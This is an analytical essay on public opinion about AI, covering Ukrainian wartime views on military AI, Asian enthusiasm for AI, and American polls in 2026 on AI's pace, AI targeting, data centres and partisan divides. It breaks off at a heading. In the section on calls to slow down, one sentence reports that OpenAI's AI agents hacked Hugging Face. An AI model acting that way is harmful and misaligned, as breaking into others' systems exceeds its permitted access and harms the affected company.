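Danger seems to explain why so many Ukrainians want to keep fighting, since their determination grew during one of the worst periods of the war. Visible success may do more than danger to shape which weapons they support. Donors in 2022 chose the drone they had seen in videos, and they could not have asked for AI guidance that had yet to prove itself. But people can also support a weapon without seeing it succeed, since 73% wanted nuclear weapons, which had won no battles for Ukraine.

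Ukrainians do not seem to be simply following Zelensky either. In an experiment described in Good Authority's *Ukrainians don't think much of Putin's peace plan*, some respondents read a real statement in which Zelensky put saving lives ahead of keeping territory. It made almost no difference to which concessions they would accept. Diplomacy had a larger effect. *Where Concessions Meet Resolve* (Alexseev and Dembitskyi, 2025) found that American, Ukrainian and European summits in August 2025 significantly increased support for a negotiated settlement. Perhaps Ukrainians already knew Zelensky's view, while the summits gave them a new reason to think talks might succeed.

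### Answering a pollster in wartime

All of these figures come from a country under martial law, which forbids national elections. According to OSW, most Ukrainians agree that they should not vote during the war. But without elections, the public can't use votes to reward or punish a government for how fast it arms, so donations, protests and polls have to take their place.

The polls mostly leave out soldiers at the front, residents of areas close to it, people under occupation and refugees abroad. This could bias the results in either direction. OSW expects that many soldiers oppose ceding territory, while people living near the front are probably more tired of the war and, in some places, readier to accept concessions. Millions have also moved within the country, so pollsters can't be sure what a representative sample would look like. They now rely more on telephone calls, which more people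 refuse to answer.

Those who do answer may hide what they think. According to JournLab, Ukrainians censored themselves in the first years of the invasion to preserve unity, though they have since become more willing to criticise their leaders. KIIS has tried to get around this by asking respondents about an acquaintance's opinion instead of their own, because people may find it easier to attribute an unpopular view to someone else. In January 2026, trust in Zelensky was 61% when KIIS asked directly and 53% when it asked about an acquaintance.

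The same method, asking people about an acquaintance, made no difference to answers about territory. Russia Matters reports that 52–54% rejected handing over the rest of the Donbas (Donetsk and Luhansk) in exchange for security guarantees, while 39–40% found such a deal painful but acceptable. This makes the polls on war aims more credible, because people who were only pretending to be defiant would probably have described their acquaintances as more willing to compromise. Dill and her colleagues also let respondents record their choices on a tablet without the interviewer's involvement, and still found overwhelming opposition to Russian control.

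Questions about weapons may be more sensitive, because a Ukrainian who doubts that software should choose targets could worry about seeming to begrudge soldiers something that might save their lives. If KIIS ever asks about autonomous weapons, it would help to ask half of its respondents about an acquaintance.

### Israel since October 2023

Israel might have been a second test. Since Hamas's assault on 7 October 2023, its army has used AI systems called Lavender and Gospel to suggest people and buildings to attack in Gaza. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI*, write that human oversight of such systems often amounted to a few seconds of rubber-stamping. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, Israelis were evenly divided on autonomous weapons.

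There is too little evidence to say whether the war changed this. Ipsos included 500 Israelis in its 27-country survey in September and October 2024, but its announcement describes only how it ran the survey. No other poll since the attack seems to have asked Israelis about military AI. JPPI's *Israeli Society Index* (2026) found in May that Israelis ranked AI fourth among the dangers to humanity, behind nuclear weapons, social media and global warming, but that ranking does not show what they think of AI in the army.

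## National pride and enthusiasm for AI in Asia, 2022–2026

People in several Asian countries are unusually keen on AI, and some writers attribute this to national pride. Unlike Ukrainians, whose pride is hard to separate from their fear of Russia, they are not fighting an invasion. *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*, an essay in The Ideas Letter, links China's optimism about AI to the memory of its humiliation by foreign powers, and describes the founders of Huawei and DeepSeek as heroes to many Chinese people.

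Each year, Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether AI products and services make them excited, and whether they make them nervous. In 2026, 83% were excited in China, 79% in India, 76% in Indonesia and 74% in South Korea, compared with 36% in Australia (Ipsos, 2026). Many people said yes to both questions. In India, 63% were nervous, so at least 42% were both excited and nervous.

Enthusiasm for AI in Asia looked weaker when people were asked to weigh it against concern. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports an early 2025 Pew Research Center survey that asked whether the growing use of AI made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Only 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians were mainly concerned, compared with 50% of Americans. But only 22% of South Koreans, 16% of Indians and 14% of Indonesians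 were mainly excited. South Koreans were much less worried than Americans but only somewhat more excited, and most of them (61%) felt both equally.

The table adds figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* and from a survey that Ipsos ran for Google in autumn 2025 and published in part. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Country | Excited by AI products, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2025 | Lean towards excitement when made to choose, 2025 | Trust their government to regulate AI, 2025 | Used AI in the past year, 2025 |
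|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | – | – | – | – |
| India | 79% | 19% | 69% | 65% | 86% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 32% | – | 76% | – |
| South Korea | 74% | 16% | 65% | 46% | 72% |
| Singapore | 61% | – | 56% | 81% | 72% |
| Japan | – | 28% | 44% | 32% | 46% |
| United States | – | 50% | 33% | 31% | 54% |

Both optimism and anxiety about AI have grown since 2022. Stanford HAI reports that the average share of respondents who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous rose from 39% to 52%, though the set of countries changed. The sharpest recent change was in India, where nervousness rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025 and excitement rose only two. Indians' attachment to their country can hardly have changed enough in a year to explain this, but it might help explain why excitement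 in India is high.

Enthusiasm for AI is also common outside Asia. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. Western publics may be the unusual ones, and Diego-Rosell (2026) highlights their high levels of worry in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*. A few days earlier, Pew, which also surveyed 37 countries in 2026, reported widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Both findings can be true, since people can feel good about a technology they use and still expect it to put others out of work.

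### Whom the pollsters reached

The Ipsos figures for India describe a small part of the country because Ipsos recruited people online, which skews its samples there as it did in its polls on autonomous weapons. In its survey for Google, 86% of Indian respondents said they had used AI in the past year and only 6% said they knew nothing about it. A few months earlier, Pew interviewed people in their homes and found that 35% of Indians had heard or read nothing about AI and only 46% had heard even a little.

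Indonesia has the same problem, since 43% of Pew's respondents there had heard nothing about AI. Pew's low figures for concern should therefore be read with caution too. In India, 26% of respondents didn't answer the question about concern and excitement, so concern looks low partly because many people gave no opinion. South Korea's results are the most reliable, because Pew interviewed people there by telephone, almost all of them answered the question, and both pollsters found little worry.

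Respondents in some countries also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, which would raise both excitement and nervousness. Subtracting nervousness from excitement removes much of this effect. In 2026 excitement exceeded nervousness by 18 points in Malaysia and 16 in India and Thailand, but only three in Singapore. In Australia nervousness exceeded excitement by 31 points. So the gap between much of Asia and Australia is real, at least among people online, though the raw percentages for India exaggerate it.

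Polls in China are also harder to interpret because AI is national policy, and criticising national policy can be risky. Neither Pew's 2025 report nor the Google survey covered China. In early 2025, researchers interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* One graduate student used DeepSeek for most things but took complaints about her university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government would not learn of them. People who take such precautions with chatbots may also be guarded with pollsters. Calling AI products exciting is hardly political, so the 83% is probably not far wrong, but a question about whether the government is pushing AI too fast would be much more sensitive.

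### Pride, growth, trust and use

National pride fits China best as an explanation for enthusiasm about AI. A year after DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025, the Chinese video generator Seedance 2.0 alarmed Hollywood. DT Next reports that many in China responded to Seedance with pride and excitement.

But Chinese enthusiasm predates these successes. In an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm (Corvino and Li, 2024, *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*). These elite students have good prospects in the industry, so they can't represent the whole country. Nationally, Stanford HAI reports that the share of Chinese people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The share rose by 12 points in Germany, which had no success like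 DeepSeek, although Germany started much lower and had more room to rise.

Pride in national achievement does not explain enthusiasm for AI well elsewhere. Indians and Indonesians are enthusiastic but mostly use chatbots built abroad, and Nigerians, who have no leading AI company either, are among the most enthusiastic people in the world. Americans are among the least enthusiastic, although their country has the strongest AI companies. South Korea is harder to judge. Its government wants to make it one of the world's top three AI powers, and people may be proud of that ambition. Yet in a 2026 Ipsos survey, only 14% of South Koreans said AI would improve the job market, while 55% expected it to make the job market worse. Nobody seems to have studied whether South Koreans who are prouder of their country's AI ambitions are also more enthusiastic about the technology.

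The second explanation is economic growth in living memory. People who have watched new technology make their families richer may expect the next one to do the same. A Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries fits this fairly well. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians, and that this optimism was often accompanied by hopes of growth and opportunity. Americans and Canadians were the most negative. In China, Ipsos found that 77% expected AI to improve the economy.

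These results reflect the growth people hope for more than the growth they remember. Brazil's economy has grown slowly for much of the past four decades. Japan's older citizens remember its boom, but Japanese respondents are lukewarm. Older people were also more worried about AI in 18 of Pew's 25 countries, though in places such as Japan they are the ones who remember the boom. Expected benefits probably explain part of the results, as they did for military AI in the nine-country survey, but those expectations may have little to do with memories of past growth.

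Trust in government seems to explain only part of the enthusiasm for AI in Asia. Singaporeans, Indonesians and Indians trust their governments to regulate AI far more than Americans trust theirs, and Poushter and colleagues found that, within countries, people who were more enthusiastic about AI generally trusted their own country more to regulate it. However, South Koreans are keener on AI than Singaporeans, although only 46% of them trust their government to regulate it, compared with 81% in Singapore. Pew also found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively but only 46% had heard of AI, so at least 43% trusted their country to regulate something they could not say they had heard of. These figures suggest that answers about regulation reflect a general view of the government.

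The fourth explanation is daily use. In Ipsos' survey for Google, excitement was highest where the most people had used AI, as in Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and India. Across the 19 countries with data on excitement, use and trust in government, excitement has a correlation of about 0.7 with both use and trust, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. With so few countries, these figures can't show which matters more.

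The survey results also can't show whether using AI makes people like it or liking it makes them use it. Heavy use does not require complete trust. In China, 79% of respondents told Ipsos that they used AI tools despite not always trusting them. South Korea and Singapore had the same level of use, 72%, but South Koreans were nine percentage points more likely to lean towards excitement.

People's hopes of gaining from AI, their trust in it and their use of it explain the broad pattern of enthusiasm, even in countries with no national AI champion to be proud of. National pride could explain some of the rest, but none of these cross-national surveys measured it.

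### Experiments on national identity

Experiments can separate national identity from the other differences between countries, and the most relevant one comes from China. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded randomly chosen internet users of either the AI competition with the United States or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They then asked participants how willing they were to share personal data.

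The reminders made people say they were more willing to share their data with private companies, though no one actually shared any. This is closer to demand for faster deployment than a poll answer about excitement is, because people were offering to give something up to help Chinese companies.

Lee and colleagues attribute the effect to nationalism, mainly because it was larger among men and people with a university education. This evidence is indirect, because the reminders also made people more likely to see data as important to Chinese companies' success in AI, and educated people may simply have drawn that conclusion more readily. Reminding people of sanctions also reminds them that a rival is trying to hold their country back, so the experiment tests pride and threat together. The study's registration, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception* (Larsen 2021), lists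 planned dates of May to September 2021, before ChatGPT existed and when few people had used a chatbot good enough to inspire national pride.

*One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026) reports studies that separate an AI system's nationality from its quality. Cheng first analysed social media posts about a domestic hardware company under sanctions, a foreign AI agent and a celebrated domestic one. People discussed the domestic agent in terms of breakthroughs and national pride, and extended their resentment about the sanctions to the foreign agent. In a survey experiment, messages about a technological threat made people feel less positive about the foreign system. In another, Cheng described the same model as coming from the respondents' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community, and concluded that people judged it partly by its origin.

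The Shanghai interviews had similar results. Seventeen of the 20 people preferred Chinese tools, usually for reasons that had little to do with performance. A schoolteacher said she was proud "that we have our own AI". Others wanted their data to stay in China, where they could at least complain if something went wrong. But some thought Chinese chatbots withheld information, and a lawyer trusted ChatGPT more because it would name specific faults in the Chinese government.

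This is decent evidence that national identity affects whose AI people prefer, but it shows little about how fast they want AI to develop. Someone could switch from ChatGPT to DeepSeek out of loyalty without wanting DeepSeek to release its next model sooner. Dislike of foreign AI could even lead people to support restrictions on it, which would slow its spread. Similar experiments on AI do not seem to exist for South Korea, India or Indonesia.

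### Whether enthusiasts want more speed

A public can be excited about AI and still want it regulated, so excitement alone does not show a demand for speed. In the survey for Google, 58% of people chose advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation over protecting industries through AI regulation. The share was 70% in South Korea but only 46% in India, the lowest of the 21 countries. Americans were half as likely as Indians to lean towards excitement, yet 53% of them chose innovation.

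The question is a poor measure of demand for speed, because it set curing diseases against protecting industries and did not mention safety. That wording favours innovation, so India's answer is more striking, while South Korea's 70% may only show that people value medicine above threatened companies. As with Apollo, people can admire AI without wanting it to move faster.

In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 79% of respondents agreed that disclosure should be required when products and services use AI, and Stanford HAI says this view was shared across all 30 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, based on a survey of 47 countries, reports that the public expects both national and international regulation. Half of the people in emerging economies thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones, but respondents everywhere had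 similar worries about the risks.

The boldest claim that publics want AI deployed faster comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which surveyed 48,500 people in 44 countries, including China, India, Indonesia and South Korea. Its summary, BCG (2026), opens with the question of whether citizens "want their governments to speed up their use of AI to deliver services". BCG said in a press release that governments have more to lose by moving too slowly than too quickly.

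The full report, *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity* (Carrasco, Littig and colleagues, 2026), bases this on a correlation. People were less satisfied with their government's online services in countries where they tended to call its adoption of AI too slow, but not in countries where they tended to call it too fast. The report's charts show the share of people in each country who thought the pace was about right, from roughly 30% to 70%, but not the share who wanted faster adoption.

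Bad government websites could also explain this result, because they leave people dissatisfied and likely to call the government slow, whatever they think of AI. Satisfaction with a website is also a narrow measure of what a government has to lose. Carrasco and colleagues themselves describe a European government that used an algorithm to detect benefit fraud and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. The scandal cost more than $13 billion and brought the government down.

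The survey also covered only regular internet users, and BCG advises governments on digital projects, so it stands to gain if they move faster. Respondents were more cautious than the headline suggests. Two-thirds were comfortable with chatbots that give round-the-clock access to public services, but 65% wanted a human involved in every case or at least in complex ones. Even a clear majority for faster adoption would have concerned public services such as tax forms and licence renewals, not how quickly companies should build more powerful models.

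None of these surveys asked people in China, India, Indonesia or South Korea whether AI as a whole was developing too fast or too slowly, a question AP-NORC asked Americans, according to Ortutay and Sanders. South Koreans who find AI exciting, for example, may want it sooner, or they may be content with companies that already release new models every few weeks. The thermostatic model would predict that they are content if AI is already arriving about as fast as they would like.

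## American opinion in 2026, during the Iran war and the calls to slow down

In 2026, pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about the pace of AI. During that year's war with Iran, American forces reportedly used AI to help choose targets. The heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and President Trump objected that China would gain. If a war, a rival or a president's appeal makes people want faster AI, the year's polls should show some sign of it.

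### Before and after the strikes on Iran

The strikes began on 28 February 2026. By then the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The polling company Morning Consult asked Americans about both subjects just before and just after the war began, surveying 1,976 adults for ITIF on 25 February and 2,200 for ARI between 6 and 8 March. The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March.

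| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | What should the United States do about AI-controlled weapons? | 21% develop and deploy, 49% research only, 13% not even research |
| ITIF, 25 February | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% yes |
| ARI, 6–8 March | Should a human operator have to approve before a military AI system can kill? | 72% support, 13% oppose |
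| ARI, 6–8 March | Should AI weapons ever be allowed to decide on their own to kill in war? | 29% yes, 57% no |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | Should the military use AI to select military targets? | 36% support, 51% oppose |

The two questions about human approval come closest to a before-and-after comparison. Support was 79% before the war and 72% a week into it, so a few people may have relaxed their views. But ITIF asked about a general principle, while ARI asked about a legal requirement, about which 15% were unsure. The figures for supporting autonomous weapons, 21% and then 29%, also don't show that support rose, because ARI asked whether such weapons should "ever" be allowed, so people who thought them unready in 2026 could still say yes. There were probably many such people, since 75% of ITIF's respondents thought AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions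 without human oversight.

Only Quinnipiac asked about using AI to select targets, as American forces were reportedly doing in Iran, and it found a slight majority against. In January, Americans in the nine-country survey had leaned towards accepting AI that identifies possible targets for air strikes. Support may have fallen since then, but the wording could also explain the difference. AI that selects targets may seem to make the choice itself rather than leave an officer to choose among possible targets.

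The war does not seem to have raised support for military AI much. No pollster asked the same question before and after the strikes began, so the polls could have missed a change of several points in either direction. No pollster asked whether the military should adopt AI faster.

The war's unpopularity may partly explain why support for AI targeting was 36%. According to *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026), an average of polls had 35% of Americans supporting the war and 48% opposing it on 1 March. By late September, 36% supported it and 56% opposed it. Support for AI targeting was almost the same as support for the war, so many people may have based their answers about AI on their opinion of the war or of the president who started it.

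Quinnipiac's breakdowns fit this explanation. The gaps between parties and between generations over using AI to select targets were too large for their opinions of AI to explain. Democrats and Republicans had fairly similar expectations of AI in their daily lives, with 59% and 52% expecting more harm than good, but 72% of Democrats and only 27% of Republicans opposed AI targeting. Generation Z adults were no more likely than baby boomers to expect harm from AI (55% against 58%), yet they opposed AI targeting by 69% to 24%, while boomers supported it by 49% to 40%.

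In the nine-country survey, by contrast, views of AI best predicted support for its military use, but respondents were rating uses in the abstract. Once a war has begun, people's answers about military AI partly reflect their views of that war.

The Iran war is unpopular, so it is a poor test of whether success creates demand for faster AI deployment. But even after the clear victory over Iraq in 1991, the share of Americans who wanted more defence spending hardly rose.

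The war also did little to increase support for forcing Anthropic to cooperate. Three days before the strikes, 53% told ITIF that AI companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. In March, ARI asked what the government should do if a company refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Negotiating limits was chosen by 41%, requiring the company to allow those uses by 12%, and banning it from doing business in the United States by 16%, while 31% were unsure. The two coercive answers add up to 28%, almost the same as the 29% before the war.

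ITIF found that 54% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported using emergency laws to make AI companies comply. Yet 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute with Anthropic. Republicans who knew of it were closely divided: 44% said penalising the company was necessary, and 39% called it overreach. Many people probably relied on their general trust in the administration or the armed forces rather than on knowledge of the dispute.

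### Why believing China was ahead did not create demand

In June, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults and found that Americans were three times as likely to think China was ahead in AI as to think the United States was. If believing that a rival leads makes people want to lead, the groups most likely to think China was ahead should have cared most about American leadership. In fact they cared less:

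| Group | China is ahead | The United States is ahead | American leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 30% | 17% | 54% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 43% | 9% | 34% |
| Men | 31% | 18% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 7% | 36% |

The belief may still have an effect. Republicans differ from Democrats in many other ways, and within each party the people who think China is ahead may care more than the rest. But any such effect is too weak to outweigh the other differences between these groups.

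Many people also did not hold the belief firmly. A third of Pew's respondents, and 37% of women, said they were not sure which country was ahead. Republican leaders had given their supporters two messages that are hard to reconcile. *People around the world see a winner on AI*, a report on attitudes to the race, cites Trump's claim that the United States leads China "by a lot" and a warning from his former adviser David Sacks that the country could lose the race if it regulated AI as the FDA regulates drugs. Only 17% of Republicans agreed with Trump that the United States was ahead.

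People must also care about leading before they will want to hurry. Most Americans told RAND in 2025 that leading mattered, but in Pew Research Center (2026), only 22% called it extremely important. Many Americans also do not see China as an enemy. AP-NORC (2026) surveyed 544 adults about China in the week before the strikes on Iran. Five percent called it a close ally, 18% friendly, and 44% neither friendly nor an enemy, so at most a third could have called it an enemy, compared with the 41% who called Russia one.

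Many Americans may also not want what the winner of an AI race would get. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Only 5% thought the people leading its development represented their interests, while 47% thought they did not and 46% didn't know enough to say. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Unlike the Royal Navy's dreadnoughts, which belonged to the state and existed only to defend it, the most capable AI models belong to companies. A voter who expects those companies to take her job has little reason to want them to move faster, even if a Chinese company is ahead.

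### The calls to slow down

In late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The same month, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow down developing the most advanced models, and other company heads also called for a slowdown. Trump objected that China would gain. Zapler reports that he also called the warnings a "HOAX" and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

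Americans were hearing the race argument and a prominent reply to it at the same time. Few of the earlier experiments had presented both. Politico published a poll on 16 September, during this debate. According to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead, though Goddard gives no figures by party.

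Many people who see AI as a threat to humanity may still hesitate to slow it down because they think a disaster is possible but unlikely. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took the poll to mean that most people believed the industry's warnings, but the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes about two-thirds of respondents as seeing a moderate risk. When The Argument (2026) asked 3,008 registered voters in May and June whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 27% said yes, and 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Someone who sees a small chance of catastrophe may accept it in order to keep up, much as many people accept some risk of nuclear war so that their country can keep nuclear weapons.

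The public looks much more cautious in Quinnipiac's September poll of 1,202 adults, taken about a week after Politico published its results. Asked what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. Most respondents (86%) supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and only 9% opposed them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI, which is a good reason to prefer slowing down to stopping.

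However, Quinnipiac's questions about slowing down did not mention losing to China. In the same survey, 69% agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China, so at least 46% both held that view and wanted American companies to slow down or stop. Claims Journal points out that the poll does not show which aim people would put first. When Politico presented the two as a choice, there was no longer a large majority for caution.

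The choice does not always have that effect. In April, Change Research posed a similar choice and still found a majority for stricter rules, which more Republicans favoured than opposed. One explanation for the difference is that people may object less to rules than to a slowdown, since a company can follow a rule without losing much time. Another is that Trump's warnings about China had persuaded some people by September. Change Research could test these explanations by asking its April question again.

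Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast when the company heads called for a slowdown. The share who thought so was almost the same in September, after the letter and the calls to slow down, as in February. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September. The main change in opinion therefore came before the dispute. Few people are likely to have taken their view from the industry, since 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

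### Why "too slow" varies from 1% to 8%

Pollsters agree closely on how many Americans think AI is moving too fast, but not on how many think it is moving too slowly. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026), Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, and Ortutay and Sanders. The Fox News poll is probably from 2025.

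| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May and June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Fox News, registered voters | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | Few |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

"Too slow" is rarest in the two polls with many undecided respondents. If Pew had made its undecided 16% choose, and they had picked one of the three answers at random, each answer would have gained about five points, giving 68% for "too fast", 24% for "about right" and 7% for "too slow". That is close to AP-NORC's result, so undecided respondents could account for most of the difference between the two polls.

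Questions about Trump's handling of AI produced a similar pattern. In AP-NORC's poll, almost everyone gave an opinion, with 31% approving and 67% disapproving. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, let people say they were not sure, and 29% did, while 19% approved and 52% disapproved. AP-NORC's higher figures for both approval and disapproval fit what one would expect if most unsure people had to pick a side, but the comparison is rough because the surveys covered different groups.

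The polls also asked about the pace of different things. Pew and YouGov asked about AI in general, AP-NORC about AI technology in the United States, and Fox News about the use of AI there. People who think China is ahead might call American development too slow while wishing that AI as a whole would slow down. Others may want their hospital to use AI sooner without wanting more powerful models. Either group could add a point or two to the share answering "too slow".

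Pollsters sometimes ask whether AI is developing as fast as people expected, and the answers are easy to confuse with how fast people want it to develop. In March, 8% told Quinnipiac that AI was developing less quickly than they had expected. Some of them may have been disappointed and others relieved. Among people with a settled opinion, probably no more than a few percent want AI to advance faster.

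### Votes on data centres

Data centres turned the national argument about the pace of AI into a local one. Companies need more data centres to keep expanding the computing power they use to train and run AI models. Trump opposed slowing construction because he thought it would endanger the American lead over China. According to Zapler, he wrote in August that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

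The share of Americans who opposed an AI data centre in their community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September, according to Quinnipiac. Zapler cites another September poll in which 11% wanted one and Republicans opposed them by three to one.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites CNBC's count. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

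These votes are stronger evidence than a poll answer, because the voters had to turn out and would live with the result, but they are weaker evidence of what Americans think about the pace of AI. When Quinnipiac offered opponents of local data centres three possible reasons in March, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A voter with those worries might oppose a large aluminium smelter just as firmly, or be happy to use a chatbot that runs in a data centre elsewhere. The places that held votes were also not typical, since a measure to restrict data centres usually reaches the ballot only where enough people already support it.

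Still, the race argument did little to sway the votes when speed placed a visible burden on local people. People could agree that the United States should stay ahead of China and still see no reason to put the building near them. Supporters of the dreadnoughts had a similar difficulty in 1909, when Lloyd George asked them to pay for the ships.

### Whether the parties are moving apart

Democrats are more cautious about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question:

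| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May and June) | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*, September) | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac, March) | 88% | 59% | 29 points |
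| American leadership is extremely or very important (Pew, June) | 34% | 54% | 20 points |

The first two rows contain the best evidence that a divide is forming. Between the start of June and the end of September, the share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast fell by 12 points, while the share of Democrats who thought so rose by five. Trump made his strongest attacks on the calls to slow down in mid-September, about ten days before AP-NORC began interviewing, so some Republicans may have followed him.

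But the two polls came from different organisations, which recruited respondents differently. Forcing people to choose does not explain the Republican fall, since 94% of Republicans had already told YouGov that the pace was too fast or about right. The difference also seems too large to be due to chance alone. Repeating the AP-NORC question could show whether the gap was growing. The party difference may also be older than Trump's September remarks, because Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast in the earlier Fox News poll.

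Other Republican answers show little sign that voters were following the president. *Trump and AI* surveyed likely voters on 15 and 16 September, a day or two after he called the warnings a hoax. Among Republicans, 73% put safety first and 18% put innovation first. Although 77% approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were unsure. Many did not know where he stood. While 42% thought he put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first and the rest were unsure. People can follow a politician's position only once they have heard it, so his statements may not yet have had their effect.

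Leaders' statements more plausibly came before voters' views on China. By December 2025, after Trump had made dominance in AI his policy, Republicans had become keener than Democrats to move fast on AI, and in June 2026 they cared much more about leading in it. This order is consistent with supporters taking up their president's cause. But Republicans also tend to support military strength more, and may have needed little persuading once politicians described AI as a contest with China. Many Republican voters rejected the president's advice on data centres, probably because they could judge their electricity bills for themselves.

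Neither party has clearly won the public's trust on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave Democrats a lead of 42% to 29% among registered voters. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll two weeks earlier. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. These differences suggest that most people do not yet connect the issue with a party. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, calls the relative lack of a partisan divide "particularly striking" when the parties disagree about almost everything else.

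The parties seem to be separating over how much the lead over China matters, and perhaps over pace, but much less over safety. Even after Trump's attacks, more than half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The divide would probably last only if voters heard consistent and opposing messages from the two parties. In the autumn of 2026 they did not, because many candidates in both parties were campaigning against the expansion of AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 71% of voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter limits.

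## Democratic control when voters want speed

In late 2026, most American voters said they preferred candidates who would limit AI more strictly, so a politician who slowed it down would have been doing roughly what they wanted. The choice would be harder if voters changed their minds. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model well ahead of any American one. For a year afterwards, 60% of Americans say in response to fairly worded trade-off questions that companies should release frontier models sooner and with less testing, and they vote for candidates who promise this. The government would then have to decide whether to obey a real demand for speed.

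### The case for obeying

People who have to live with a technology have a strong claim to decide how much risk to take with it. Governments already let majorities impose deadly risks, for example by supporting higher speed limits, so a government that refuses to let them do the same with AI has to explain what is different.

Voters can remove a politician who ignores them, but they can't vote out the staff of a safety agency or the board of a company. Both also have their own interests. A company that is ahead may gain from a rule that slows everyone down, and an agency is more likely to be blamed for a disaster it allowed than for a cure it delayed. If faster models brought forward a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, holding the models back for six months would lead to 5,000 more deaths. Nobody could say which patients had died because of the delay, so officials might never have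 to answer for it.

Officials who overruled the public might not be more cautious. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that people with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. Governments that got used to overruling voters on AI might do so to speed up deployment.

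Even if a government drops its rules, a company that thinks its model is unsafe may still refuse to release it. That frustrates the majority, though a business is normally free not to sell something. The risk to democratic control is greater when a few companies agree to hold back, because voters then have no other supplier and no one they can vote out.

### The case for restraint

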